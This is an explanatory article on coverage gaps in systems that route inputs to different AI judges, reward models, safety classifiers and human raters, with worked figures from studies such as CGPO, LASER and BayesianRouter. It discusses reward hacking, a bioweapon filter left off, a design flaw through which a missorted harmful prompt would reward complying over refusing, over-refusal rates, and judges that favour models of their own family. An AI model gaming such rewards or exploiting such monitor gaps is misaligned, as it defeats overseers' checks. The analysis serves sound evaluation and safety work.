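# Coverage gaps when different inputs are judged by different evaluators

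## What a coverage gap is

A coverage gap is a part of a system's inputs that goes to an evaluator unfit to judge it, or to no evaluator, while the system looks sound on average. An evaluator is any person or program that judges inputs or outputs. Evaluators include judges (AI models or fixed rules that score other models' output), raters (people who label or score items), and monitors (AI systems that check live traffic for harmful or forbidden content), as well as journal referees and exam markers.

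Few such systems send every input to every evaluator. A social media company sends Arabic posts to people who read Arabic, and a journal sends a statistics paper to a statistician. The assignment rule is the procedure that decides which evaluators see each input. It may be one line of code that checks the language of a post, or a trained model, which engineers call a router. The set of evaluators is a mixture if each input goes to only one or a few of them, and a panel if they all judge the same input and their verdicts are combined, for instance by majority vote. A panel can outvote a bad member, but a bad member of a mixture may have the only vote on the inputs it receives. It therefore matters a great deal which slice (a defined part of the inputs, such as one topic, language or task type) the assignment rule sends to that member.

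### How verdicts train a model

Evaluators also shape AI models during training. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out the usual sequence. Developers take a model that has learned to predict text and train it further on good answers written by people. Such answers are expensive, and for qualities like tone no single answer is the correct one. So the developers next ask raters an easier question: which of these two answers to the same prompt is better? From the comparisons they fit a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, r. The standard assumption, known as the Bradley-Terry model, is that a rater's choice between answers A and B depends only on the difference between their numbers:

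P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Adding ten points to every answer's score doesn't change these probabilities, so a reward is meaningful only relative to other rewards from the same model.

The last step trains the policy, which is the AI model seen as a rule for producing outputs. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point. In cheaper variants, a capable language model can replace the human raters and pick the better answer, or a program can check the result and return 1 or 0, which is often possible in mathematics and coding. One training run can also use different evaluators for different prompts. *The Perfect Blend* (Xu, Helenowski and colleagues, 2024)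 does this with a "mixture of judges", in which each type of task has its own judges and reward model.

Liu and colleagues point out that a reward model may fit the collected comparisons well on average and still be a poor training target, because training pushes the policy toward the answers that the reward model overrates. This is usually called reward hacking.

### What goes into the average

Suppose the assignment rule sends a share w₁ of the inputs to the first evaluator, w₂ to the second, and so on, and let a₁, a₂ and so on be each evaluator's accuracy on the inputs it actually receives. Overall accuracy is then

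A = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

where the shares add up to 1. Take one evaluator that is 97% accurate on 95% of inputs and another that is 60% accurate on the remaining 5%:

0.95 × 0.97 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.9215 + 0.0300 = 0.9515

The average accuracy is about 95.2%, which doesn't show that one evaluator does little better than chance on yes-or-no questions. That evaluator judges only 5% of the inputs but produces 41% of all the errors (2 percentage points out of 4.85). Even if it were always wrong, the overall accuracy would still be above 92%. Its share also stays at 5% only as long as nobody has a reason to move more inputs to it.

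*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) gives nearly the same sum for a scoring system in which simple rules handle clear responses and an AI judge handles ambiguous ones. The system's error is each route's share of responses times its error, summed over both routes. Crayton counts false alarms as positive errors and misses as negative ones, so the errors of two bad routes can cancel out. The system had to flag unsupported claims about films, cities and scientists that do not exist. In an audit of 288 responses, its F1 score, a common measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, was 0.916. But the false alarm rate varied with the wording of the prompt, from 1 in 38 to 7 in 21. The counts are small, and a statistical test could not rule out that the true rates were equal, so the case illustrates how a pooled score can mislead but gives no estimate of how often this happens.

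A larger study comes closer to the worked example. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had 60 judges (ten models, each with three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort) mark 600 answers to very difficult exam questions, with the correct answers provided. The judges averaged 96.5% accuracy, but scored only about 62 to 66% on the 47 items where they disagreed most. The 96.5% somewhat overstates their accuracy, because where at least nine in ten judges agreed, the researchers took the majority verdict as the truth, so any error the majority shared was counted as correct.

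The problem is older than AI judges. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner and Carneiro, 2019) showed that programs reading medical scans could look good overall while their performance differed by up to 20% on clinically important subsets that nobody had labelled as such. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) described an AI judge that passed a reliability test in aggregate, but only 58 of its 154 verdicts on the precise instruction following subset matched the reference preference under the strict rubric. When a rule assigns inputs to different evaluators, the weak subset may have its own evaluator that nobody has tested separately.

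### Five kinds of gap

The simplest coverage gap is a set of inputs that no evaluator judges. Anthropic runs classifiers that block its models from helping with biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), those classifiers did not run on any traffic through the company's human-feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. A flag meant for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging. Anthropic later searched the transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse. Its February 2026 risk report, published while the gap was open, did not cover these platforms.

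More often an evaluator exists and is simply inaccurate on its slice. In 2022 the consultancy BSR reviewed how Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had moderated posts during the Israeli-Palestinian violence of May 2021. Meta had wrongly removed a good deal of Arabic content. One possible cause, which BSR urged Meta to investigate, was that its Arabic classifiers made more errors on Palestinian Arabic than on other dialects. (For Hebrew, Meta had no hostile-speech classifier at all, which is a gap of the plainest kind.)

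Severity is how harshly an evaluator scores items of equal quality, and leniency is low severity. A lenient evaluator errs toward passing items, which accuracy alone does not reveal. Suppose a slice has 50 good and 50 bad items. One evaluator passes all the good items and 40 of the bad ones, while another rejects all the bad items and 40 of the good ones. Both are 60% accurate, but the false acceptance rate, the share of bad items that an evaluator passes, is 80% for the first and zero for the second. This difference matters a lot when the items are requests for dangerous information or answers that a policy is learning from.

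Real judges do differ this much in the direction of their mistakes. Vaugrante and Hagendorff took 124 items on which nearly all their judges agreed and measured what share of each model's few errors came from accepting a wrong answer. The share was 0% for three of the ten models and 100% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. (This is a share of errors, not a false acceptance rate.) A related model had written the answers, which may partly explain Gemini's result. Over all 600 items, longer instructions in the prompt cut the share from 81.3% to 52.4%, with hardly any change in accuracy.

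An unrepresentative evaluator may be careful and consistent but still apply standards that the people affected do not share. Developers commonly pool everyone's preferences into a single reward signal, and Liu and colleagues warn that this can systematically favour majority groups. If a community supplied very few of the raters, the reward model might predict its raters' judgments almost perfectly and still be the wrong evaluator for that community's prompts. Measuring its accuracy against more labels from the same pool would not reveal the problem.

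Finally, a good evaluator may exist and never receive the input. BSR also suspected that Arabic posts at Meta may not have reached reviewers who understood the dialect. In the accuracy formula, this looks the same as an inaccurate evaluator, since a reviewer of Gulf Arabic will score badly on Palestinian posts. The remedy is different, though, because the posts can go to a colleague who already understands the dialect, and the reviewer doesn't need retraining. Meta (2025) reports that in November 2024 it launched a system that sends content to the moderators most likely to understand its dialect. The company expects fewer errors but gives no figures.

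### Noise, shared blind spots and hard slices

Raters often disagree about the same item without there being a coverage gap. Some disagreement is random, as when a tired rater marks one sentence too high and the next too low. Averaging over more raters or items reduces these errors. Adding items from the affected slice does not reduce the errors in a coverage gap, because the evaluator has the same weakness on the new items. In practice, the two kinds of error can be hard to tell apart. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff had people rate sentences, agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect was 0.86 for sentiment but 0.68 for toxicity. Part of that difference is probably real disagreement about what counts as toxic. If the disagreement follows the groups raters belong to, the problem is closer to unrepresentativeness than to noise.

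A coverage gap also differs from a blind spot that all the evaluators share. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine AI judges from seven model families 1,000 items that asked whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The answer key was the majority of 100 human labels. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Kohli measures the overlap with a formula from survey statistics. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of c, the number of effectively independent votes is k / (1 + (k − 1)c), which is 2.18 for nine judges and a correlation of 0.391.

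No rule for choosing among these nine judges can get those 51 items right. In a coverage gap, by contrast, sending the input to a different judge would improve the verdict. Shared errors can also favour the party being judged. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), AI judges tended to overstate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same provider or family.

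A slice can be so difficult that every available evaluator does badly on it. Read literally, the definition counts this as a coverage gap, because the assigned evaluator is inaccurate on the slice while the average looks fine. But the assignment rule does not seem to be the problem, since any other choice would have been as bad.

*No Subclass Left Behind* (2020), a paper on image classifiers and similar programs, gives two reasons a program may do poorly on a subclass, or slice, of its inputs. The slice may be inherently hard because its members closely resemble those of another class, or it may only be rare, so that training for average performance neglects it. A slice that is only rare is an ordinary coverage gap, because someone could train or hire a specialist for it.

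For an inherently hard slice, how much a panel would narrow the gap depends largely on whether the evaluators fail on the same items. Nine judges who are each right 60% of the time on yes-or-no questions, with independent errors, would reach about 73% by majority vote. In that case, giving different inputs to different evaluators is part of the problem, and a panel would narrow the gap. If their errors coincide completely, the vote stays at 60%. Kohli's results suggest that current AI judges are much closer to complete overlap. They also suggest that difficulty is only a minor cause, since items being hard for every judge explained just 6.8% of the panel's shortfall against independent voting on the main dataset.

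The word "available" in the definition is also loose. Vaugrante and Hagendorff settled their 47 most disputed items by hand, so a person with enough time could apparently judge what the AI judges could not. A system that relied on those judges alone would have the kind of coverage gap where the right evaluator is missing. It therefore makes sense to call a slice a coverage gap if some evaluator that the operator could realistically obtain, including a panel or a slow human expert, would do clearly better on it. If none could, the slice is a limit of current judgement. Its accuracy should still be reported separately, because the average is just as misleading for the people who depend on those verdicts.

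### Why anyone accepts the risk

A panel can outvote a weak member, but one reason to use a mixture instead is cost, since a panel of seven AI judges needs seven calls for every input. With human reviewers, a panel is often impossible. BSR reports that on peak days in May 2021 Meta's caseload rose to as much as ten times its usual level, and the company did not have enough Arabic and Hebrew speakers to read everything once. Adding reviewers who could not read the posts would not have helped.

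The other reason is that specialists can judge better. Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels*, tested this with seven AI judges on LLMBar, a set of paired answers that includes deliberately misleading ones. The best single judge was right 68.2% of the time, and the full panel of seven was right 66.9% of the time. A small common panel, with specialists added for particular subsets of the data, reached 73.3% with about 3.5 calls per item. The full panel apparently did worse because judges that were weak on a subset added wrong votes.

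Routing does not always perform best. On a set of mathematics problems, the full panel of five was slightly more accurate than the routed version (93.1% against 92.0%), though it used almost three times as many calls. Even on LLMBar, a trained formula that weighted all seven verdicts had a lower squared error than routing (0.180 against 0.188), though it used twice as many calls. The main advantage of mixtures is therefore that they use fewer calls, but they also improve accuracy when judges have distinct strengths and the alternative is a simple panel.

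To set up the routing, Zhu and colleagues start with a set of items with known labels and a list of slices declared in advance. They add a specialist to a slice only if it reduces the error there by more than a set threshold on held-out items. An input that belongs to no declared slice goes only to the common panel, even if that panel judges it badly.

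## Judges and reward models assigned by type of prompt

The phrase "mixture of judges" comes from Constrained Generative Policy Optimization (CGPO), a training method that Xu and colleagues at Meta published in 2024. They divide the training prompts into non-overlapping tasks, and a prompt's task alone determines which reward model and which judges score the policy's responses. They sort the prompts while collecting them, or have a language model sort them using definitions of the tasks. Zhu and colleagues keep a common panel for inputs that fit no declared slice, but CGPO has no such fallback.

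### Five tasks and their judges

The experiments used five tasks: general chat, instruction following, mathematics and coding, engagement (writing replies that users will like) and harmful intent. The first three tasks shared a helpfulness reward model, a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3. Engagement and harmful intent each had their own reward model. The one for harmful intent, the safety reward model, was an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. Xu and colleagues added a safety judge because this model was not accurate enough on its own.

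The other reward models were also unreliable on their own. In one example, a solution to a sum that reached the wrong answer, 15, scored 4.75, while one that reached the right answer, −15, scored 4.59. Another example asked for a program that recognises perfect cubes. A program that looked the number up in a partly wrong list scored 1.8, and one that tried to calculate the answer scored 0.96. Xu and colleagues label the second program high quality, but it takes a square root instead of a cube root. A judge that runs the code would find that it rejects 27.

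Each judge returns only pass or fail:

| Judge | How it works | Where it applies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | Compares the final answer with the known one | Mathematics and coding |
| Coding | Runs the program through a set of tests | Mathematics and coding |
| Precise instruction following | Checks requirements such as length or forbidden words by matching text | Instruction following |
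| False refusal | A fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 that detects refusals | General chat and one other task |
| Factuality | The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, given the correct answer | General chat, but only trivia and school science questions |
| Safety | LlamaGuard2, a model trained to recognise unsafe content | Harmful intent |

A seventh judge, for style, serves two tasks, but the paper does not describe how it works.

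The reward combines the two kinds of evaluator. In the version of CGPO that did best on mathematics and coding, the reward model scores the policy's answer and a fixed baseline answer to the same prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula turns the difference into a probability that the new answer is better. Then the judges come in:

reward = P(answer preferred to baseline) if every assigned judge passes the answer, and 0 if any judge fails it

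Every judge assigned to a task can veto a response, whatever the reward model's score, but judges for other tasks have no influence on it. The algorithm also shrinks the reward as the policy drifts from its starting point.

These vetoes vary in severity. The mathematics judge looks for the answer in the response's final sentence, so it fails a correct solution that puts the answer somewhere else. Xu and colleagues accept this because it also teaches the policy to follow the requested format. For the judges that are language models, the algorithm chooses whichever of the words "pass" and "fail" is more probable. This sets the cut-off at even odds for both safety and false refusals, although the two kinds of mistake have very different consequences.

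The optimiser settings also depend on the task. For tasks with precise judges, such as mathematics, the developers let the policy drift further from its starting point and sample more answers per prompt. They keep it closer to that point for general chat, which has no precise judges. This is a sensible allowance for weak evaluators, but it seems to rest on the developers' impression of the judges, because they publish no accuracy figure for any of them.

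The experiments support using judges. The researchers also trained a policy with PPO, a standard algorithm, using one merged reward model and no judges. On a test of beginner programming with no worked examples in the prompt, that policy solved 0.2% of the problems, compared with 51% before this stage of training and 63% for CGPO. With four worked examples, both policies solved 62%, so the collapse probably had more to do with how the PPO policy presented its code than with its ability to write it. Without the judges, CGPO's coding scores also fell sharply after about 180 training steps. But the researchers removed all the judges at once and never tried applying every judge to every prompt, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether to divide judges by task.

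### A harmful prompt filed as general chat

Coverage is incomplete even within the general chat task. The factuality judge must be given the correct answer, so it works only on the trivia and science questions. No judge checks the facts in responses to the prompts taken from two large collections of ordinary conversations.

A sorting error could do more harm if, for example, a request for bomb-making instructions were misclassified as general chat. Xu and colleagues report no test of misclassified prompts, so what follows is an inference from their design.

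When a harmful prompt is missorted into general chat, the policy writes several responses, some of which refuse and some of which comply. The false-refusal judge receives each response without the prompt, and its training labels recorded only whether a response was a refusal, so it cannot tell a wrongful refusal from a proper one. This works well enough on correctly sorted prompts, because nothing in general chat should call for a refusal. On the missorted prompt, the judge fails the proper refusals, and their reward drops to zero. The responses that comply pass, and the helpfulness reward model scores them between 0 and 1. LlamaGuard2 might have stopped them, but it is used only for the harmful-intent task. The algorithm subtracts the batch's average reward from each response's reward, so a zero makes refusing less likely in future and any above-average reward makes complying more likely.

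An evaluator like this is worse than a lenient one because it rejects good responses and passes bad ones. Adding LlamaGuard2 to general chat would fix only half of the problem, since it would fail the responses that comply, but the other judge would still fail the refusals. A false-refusal judge that also read the prompt would be a better fix.

Several things limit the damage. The helpfulness reward model may have learned to score dangerous answers low, because its training data included a well-known set of comparisons about harmlessness. Correctly filed harmful prompts push the policy the other way in the same update, and the tight limit on drift in general chat also helps. A few misfiled prompts would probably do very little. A type of harmful request that regularly looked like ordinary curiosity would be more worrying. Sorting is difficult here because general chat deliberately includes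 XSTest, a set of prompts for catching exaggerated caution, so the sorter has to separate harmless prompts that look dangerous from ones that are.

The published safety results are consistent with this explanation but don't confirm it. Before CGPO, the policy gave unsafe answers to 3% of adversarial prompts and wrongly refused about 16% of harmless ones. After CGPO, in the version described above, those rates were 5% and 4%. Two other versions of CGPO had fewer unsafe answers (2% and 1%) but more wrongful refusals (12% and 24%). An ordinary trade-off between unsafe answers and wrongful refusals could produce all of these numbers, and Xu and colleagues don't break them down by task. They also measured unsafe answers with a classifier similar to the safety judge, so both may have missed the same unsafe answers.

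### Routers that learn whom to ask

CGPO requires someone to know in advance which reward model suits which task. Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *LASeR*, let an algorithm find out during training. They treat the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and has to divide the plays between trying new machines and using the best one so far. Here the machines are reward models. Their method, LASER, picks one reward model for each batch of 16 prompts, the one with the highest value of

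c·θₖ + α √(cᵀ Aₖ⁻¹ c)

The vector c summarizes the batch as an average over its prompts. The vector θₖ holds what the router has learned about reward model k, so the first term is that model's expected payoff on this kind of batch. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. Aₖ records the batches on which the router has already used model k, and the bonus shrinks as similar batches accumulate. The constant α sets the weight given to exploration.

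LASER averaged 76.3% on three reasoning tests with four reward models and a small Llama 3 policy. Using only the reward model with the best leaderboard ranking gave 74.9%, the best method of combining all four gave 75.4%, and choosing one at random for each batch gave 74.7%. On everyday prompts, the router's choice of reward model depended on the type of prompt. It used the Qwen reward model for about half of the mathematics prompts, and chose two others, Olmo and Eurus, more often for creative writing. These choices roughly match each model's strengths on a public leaderboard that the router had no access to.

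Wu and Lu (2025) argue in *Reward Model Routing in Alignment* that choosing one reward model for a whole batch is too coarse. Their BayesianRouter chooses one for each pair of responses. To give the router some initial knowledge of the candidates, they ran four small reward models offline on 50,402 pairs labelled by people and recorded which models agreed with the labels. They then trained a small language model to turn a prompt and its two responses into a vector, and learned a matching vector for each reward model. The product of the two vectors is high where that reward model tends to beat the others.

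During the policy's training, the router treats each reward model's vector as uncertain. It represents its current belief about model n as a bell-shaped distribution with mean μₙ and spread Σₙ, and takes the offline vector as the starting mean. For every new pair it draws one random vector from each distribution and chooses the model with the highest product:

wₙ ~ N(μₙ, Σₙ), then n* = the n for which h·wₙ is largest

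The router uses Thompson sampling. A reward model with a short record has a wide distribution, so the router sometimes draws a high value for it and tries it again. After each trial, the router updates only the chosen model's distribution.

BayesianRouter produced a better policy than any single reward model on all five benchmarks, though the margins were small. On grade-school mathematics, for example, its policy scored 75.7%, compared with 74.5% for the policy trained with the best single reward model.

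### The slice where routing failed

Wu and Lu also tested the offline stage by itself, which shows more directly how well it chooses models. On 1,723 held-out pairs from one of its training datasets, the model the router picked was right 90.3% of the time, compared with 83.2% for a majority vote of all four models and 81.4% for the best single model. On 2,939 pairs from an unfamiliar benchmark, RewardBench 2, almost all of this advantage disappeared. The table gives the percentage of correct choices. The paper does not state the size of each slice, but the sizes below are consistent with the percentages and add up to the correct total.

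| Slice | Pairs | Router | Best single model | Majority vote | Random choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factuality | 957 | 84.9 | 84.3 | 77.7 | 79.9 |
| Precise instruction following | 282 | 65.6 | 70.9 | 67.7 | 66.0 |
| Mathematics | 372 | 86.8 | 90.1 | 85.8 | 82.8 |
| Safety | 1,000 | 96.2 | 97.6 | 96.5 | 92.8 |
| Focus (staying on topic) | 328 | 92.1 | 95.7 | 90.9 | 87.8 |
| All | 2,939 | 87.9 | 87.7 | 85.6 | 84.5 |

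Overall, the router got 2,584 pairs right, eight more than the best single model. Different models did best on different slices, and on four of the five slices the best model for that slice beat the router. A fixed rule in the style of CGPO, sending each slice to the model that did best on it, would have got 2,632 pairs right, or 89.6%. This comparison is unfair to the router because the rule uses the test results to choose the models. But it suggests that a simple list assigning a model to each task, drawn up from a modest number of labelled examples, could compete with a learned router on unfamiliar data.

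On precise instruction following, the router did no better than choosing a model at random. It got 185 of 282 pairs right, and random choice got 186. The best single model got 200, although some of that gap may be luck with so few pairs. These pairs make up about 10% of the total but account for 27% of the router's errors.

Wu and Lu removed every pair on which all four models were wrong, so for each of the router's 97 errors in this slice, some model in the pool had the right answer. By the previous section's definition, these errors are failures of assignment rather than blind spots shared by all the evaluators. But no assignment rule could have prevented some of them, probably, because a model can be right by chance. If four models chose by coin toss, at least one would be correct 94% of the time, and no router could predict which one.

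The pool may have lacked a suitable evaluator. CGPO uses a text-matching program for prompts of this kind because, as Xu and colleagues note, reward models often perform poorly on them. BayesianRouter had only reward models to choose from. Nguyen and colleagues state that their own method requires that, for every input, at least one reward model in the pool agrees reasonably well with human judgement.

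### A reward with no correct answers in it

The offline stage learns from human labels, but nobody labels the new responses that a policy generates during training. LASER and BayesianRouter keep learning by using the policy's training loss instead. When the loss is low on pairs that a reward model labelled, the router rates that model higher.

Both systems mainly train the policy by direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that learns from pairs of responses without a separate score for each. Take a pair of responses, A and B. Let m measure how far the policy has moved toward A and away from B compared with a reference copy of itself. (Formally, m is the growth in the log-probability of A minus the growth for B, times a constant.) The loss then depends on which response the reward model picks:

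loss if it picks A = ln(1 + e^−m)

loss if it picks B = ln(1 + e^m)

The second loss is larger than the first by exactly m. If m is 1, the losses are 0.31 and 1.31. So on any given pair, the router's reward is higher when the reward model agrees with the policy, whether or not the policy is right.

This bias toward agreement is absent at the start of DPO training because the policy and its reference copy are identical, so m is zero for every pair and both losses are 0.69. During training, the policy moves toward the preferences of whichever reward models did the early labelling, and those models begin to look better. The formulas suggest that early choices could reinforce themselves, though neither paper tests this. For reasoning tasks, LASER adds a second term to the loss, which is high when the policy gives the preferred response a low probability. From the first batch, this term favours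 reward models that pick responses the policy was already likely to write.

Nguyen and colleagues reasonably defend their choice by arguing that a low loss shows that the reward model's rankings are informative and consistent enough for the policy to learn. Random labels are hard to learn, so the method should avoid noisy reward models, and it does. When the researchers added noise to the scores, LASER lost 0.55 percentage points of accuracy, against 1.6 for a method that used the reward models in a fixed order. But this protects only against random error, because a policy can very easily learn a consistent error, such as always preferring the longer answer.

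They also point out that a policy usually starts with some ability to tell good responses from bad. In their check on labelled pairs, the policy's probabilities favored the better response only slightly.

Two experiments suggest that the loss is still a useful signal on average. In one, Nguyen and colleagues replaced it with a reward given to the router when the preferred answer was correct and the rejected one wrong. The average on the reasoning tests fell from 76.2% to 73.9%. One possible reason is that this reward is zero whenever both answers are right or both are wrong, which leaves the router with little to learn from.

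In the other experiment, Wu and Lu replayed the RewardBench 2 pairs as if they were training data and counted how often the model chosen by the router labelled them correctly. In one variant, the router got a reward of 1 if the chosen model's loss on a pair was no higher than the average over all four models, and 0 otherwise. By the formulas above, this rewards the router for picking a model that agrees with the policy, except where all four models agree. Labelling accuracy rose from 85.7% to 87.7%, which should not have happened if agreement with the policy were worthless, so the policy's preferences evidently carried information about which response was better. They are probably least informative where the policy is weak, which is also where a router most needs help, but this is a guess because neither paper gives the online router's accuracy by slice.

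In the same replay, random choice labelled 84.5% of the pairs correctly. The online router alone reached 85.7%, about the same as a majority vote and below the best single model. The offline router alone reached 87.9%, and the two together reached 88.2%. Most of the gain therefore came from the human labels. Learning from the loss added about one percentage point to random choice and nine correct pairs to the offline router.

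LASER scored 85.5% in this test. Wu and Lu report that its algorithm often settled on one reward model after a few batches. They suspect that it had seen too few examples of each model and that the batches were too similar. The entrenchment described above could also have contributed. Once a router settles on one model, a mixture configured with four is in practice a single evaluator, with all of that evaluator's weak slices.

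This is hard to reconcile with the varied choices that Nguyen and colleagues observed, but the set-ups differed. For everyday prompts, Nguyen and colleagues filled each batch from a single category, so a batch of mathematics looked very different from a batch of creative writing. They also went through the data about ten times, while Wu and Lu went through it once. Wu and Lu were also testing a competitor to their own method, so they may not have tuned it as well as they could have.

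Language models tend to rate their own writing more highly, so Nguyen and colleagues warn that the router could favour a reward model built on the same base model as the policy because of this bias rather than the quality of its judgments. None of the reward models in their main experiments shared a base with the Llama policy. In a larger test, however, the policy was Qwen2.5-32B, and the pool included RISE-Judge-Qwen2.5-32B, whose name indicates the same base. LASER's policy won 54.4% of comparisons against a policy trained with the best single reward model, but the paper doesn't report how often the router chose that judge.

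### What developers disclose about each judge

Xu and colleagues identify the model or rule behind nearly all of their judges and print the templates for the ones that are language models. The closest they come to measuring quality is an accuracy figure for the classifier that supplied the engagement reward model's training data. It ranked a reply that users liked above one they disliked about 89% of the time.

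*It's Just a Small Weapon* (November 2026) goes further. The paper studies what happens to a model's character when training rewards misbehaviour, and it lists the model and prompt for every judge by role, such as deciding whether an answer is harmful or whether a model has lied. The researchers had a second judge from a different model family repeat four of their most important measures on samples of 250 to 300 items. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance matches and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Kappa was 0.88 for harmfulness and between 0.88 and 0.99 for the other three measures. These figures are high, but Kohli's results show that judges from different families can agree and still be wrong.

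The company that provides the harm judge blocked some of the prompts and responses, so the judge gave no verdict on them. The researchers used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to score those items instead, and none of the comparisons changed.

The four repeated measures do not include the two judges that supplied the training reward, one for helpfulness and one for compliance with a written constitution. Both used Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same model as the harm judge, so the harmfulness result is some indirect evidence that they were reliable. But a model can be reliable on one question and poor on another. An error in either of these judges would also have changed the policy itself, not just a measurement.

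## Matching human raters to items by skill

LASER and BayesianRouter learn during training which reward model suits which prompts. Anyone who hires human raters has much the same problem of matching raters to items, often with hundreds of raters and little information about any of them. Most research on this problem comes from crowdsourcing, where a requester pays many online workers small sums to label items.

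### Estimating skill without an answer key

The standard starting point is Dawid and Skene's (1979) *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, which combines patient records from several doctors when the true answers are unknown. The model gives each rater a table of error probabilities. For a yes-or-no question, one row holds the probabilities that the rater answers yes or no when the truth is yes, and the other row holds them for when the truth is no. Each rater has a single table for all items, and the model assumes that raters make their errors independently.

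The fitting procedure can start with the majority vote as a rough guess at the true labels, and fill in each rater's table by comparing their answers with that guess. It then uses the tables to recalculate how probable each label is on each item, which gives more influence to raters who seem reliable. It repeats both steps until the estimates barely change. Raters must label some of the same items, because a single answer on an item is no evidence of whether that answer is right.

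Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (2014), work through a case with two categories, where 20% of items belong to category 1 and 80% to category 2. Two raters put an item in category 1 and a third puts it in category 2. According to their tables, the chances of those three answers are 0.75, 0.65 and 0.10 if the item belongs to category 1, and 0.40, 0.30 and 0.80 if it belongs to category 2. Multiplying by how common each category is gives

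category 1: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975

category 2: 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768

Dividing these by their sum gives 11% and 89%. The model favors category 2 despite the majority vote, partly because that category is more common and partly because the third rater is more accurate.

The model corrects well for raters who say yes too often, by giving their yes answers less weight than their no answers. If a rater's answers are unrelated to the truth, the two rows of their table are identical and their answers don't affect the result. But the model cannot recover the truth if too many raters are systematically wrong.

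### One table for two topics

The single table causes problems when a rater's skill depends on the topic. Suppose three people answer yes-or-no questions, 95% of them everyday questions and 5% medical. Ana is right on 95% of the everyday questions but can only guess at the medical ones. Ben and Carla are nurses, and each is right on 70% of the everyday questions and 90% of the medical ones. The correct answer is equally likely to be yes or no, and the three people's errors are independent within each topic.

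Given plenty of answers, a Dawid–Skene model would estimate Ana's accuracy at 89.9% and that of each nurse at 71.4%. Now Ana answers yes to a medical question and both nurses answer no. The model's odds in favour of yes are

(0.899 / 0.101) × (0.286 / 0.714)² ≈ 1.4

which is a probability of about 59%. In fact Ana's answer carries no information here, and the nurses are right almost 99% of the time when they agree. The model sides with Ana in every such dispute, on both topics.

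| Method | Everyday questions | Medical questions | All questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority vote | 88.9% | 90.0% | 89.0% |
| One table per person | 95.0% | 50.0% | 92.8% |
| One table per person and topic | 95.0% | 90.0% | 94.8% |

Replacing the majority vote with Dawid–Skene raises overall accuracy by almost four points and makes the medical labels no better than coin tosses.

Mandal, Kong and colleagues (2023) show in *Spectral Clustering for Crowdsourcing with Inherently Distinct Task Types* that better estimates of skill would not solve this. In their extreme example, all workers are usually right on one type of task and equally often wrong on the other. If a voting rule gives each worker only one weight, the error cannot fall exponentially on both types as the requester adds workers, even if the rule's designer knows every worker's exact skill on each type. Separate weights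 for each type achieve this because they can reverse a worker's yes-or-no answers on the type that worker usually gets wrong.

If nobody has recorded the item types, the algorithm infers two groups of items from the pattern of agreement in the answers and fits a separate model to each. The researchers tested this on four datasets with three ways of estimating the weights, and splitting the items reduced the error in nine of the twelve combinations. On Bluebird, which has 108 items and 39 workers, splitting reduced the best method's error from 17.6% to 13.0%. On another dataset, it raised one method's error from 30.8% to 40.8%. Two of the four datasets were partly simulated. For these, the researchers divided the items into an easy half and a hard half and generated the missing answers to match, which favours an algorithm that looks for two groups.

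*REALM* (2026) applies the same idea to fine-tuning language models, with a separate level of expertise for each annotator and task. The drawback of all such models is that they have more to estimate. A worker who answers 200 questions in the example above sees only about ten medical ones. Ten answers are barely enough to distinguish a guesser from someone who is right 70% of the time, so the tables for the rare topic are the least reliable.

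### Who chooses the item

Weighting the answers afterwards helps only if at least one competent person answered. The requester would rather send each item to a suitable person, but has a limited budget, items of several types, and workers whose skills are unknown. Testing a worker's skills uses money that could have bought an answer from a proven worker. In *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing*, Hettiachchi, Kostakos and Goncalves (2021) list the clues researchers use to estimate skill, including work history, behaviour on the page and test questions with known answers. They also note that commercial platforms have adopted few of the resulting methods.

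*Bandit-Based Task Assignment for Heterogeneous Crowdsourcing* (Zhang, Ma and Sugiyama, 2018) takes from earlier work a distinction between pull systems, in which workers find their own tasks, and push systems, in which software assigns the tasks. Pull systems make use of what workers know about their own abilities, but nobody has to take a difficult or badly paid item, and overconfident workers may choose items that they judge badly. Push systems can make sure that every item gets an answer, but the answer may come from someone who knows nothing about the subject.

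Assadi, Hsu and Jabbari (2015), in *Online Assignment of Heterogeneous Tasks in Crowdsourcing Markets*, combine the two. Workers declare which tasks they can do and what they want to be paid, and the system chooses among these offers to assign as many tasks as possible within a fixed budget. If specialists charge more, this goal favours leaving their tasks undone, since ten cheap tasks count for more than one expensive task.

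### The Dual Task Assigner

Ho and Vaughan (2012), in *Online Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing Markets*, proposed a push method for workers who arrive one at a time and often come back. The requester decides how many times workers should do each type of task. Each worker has a fixed skill for each type, between 0 and 1, which is the average value of their work. The method, called the Dual Task Assigner, has four steps:

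1. For a set share γ of the arrivals (10% in most of the experiments), give each worker the type of task they have done least, and score the work.
2. Average the scores to get an estimated skill û for each worker on each type.
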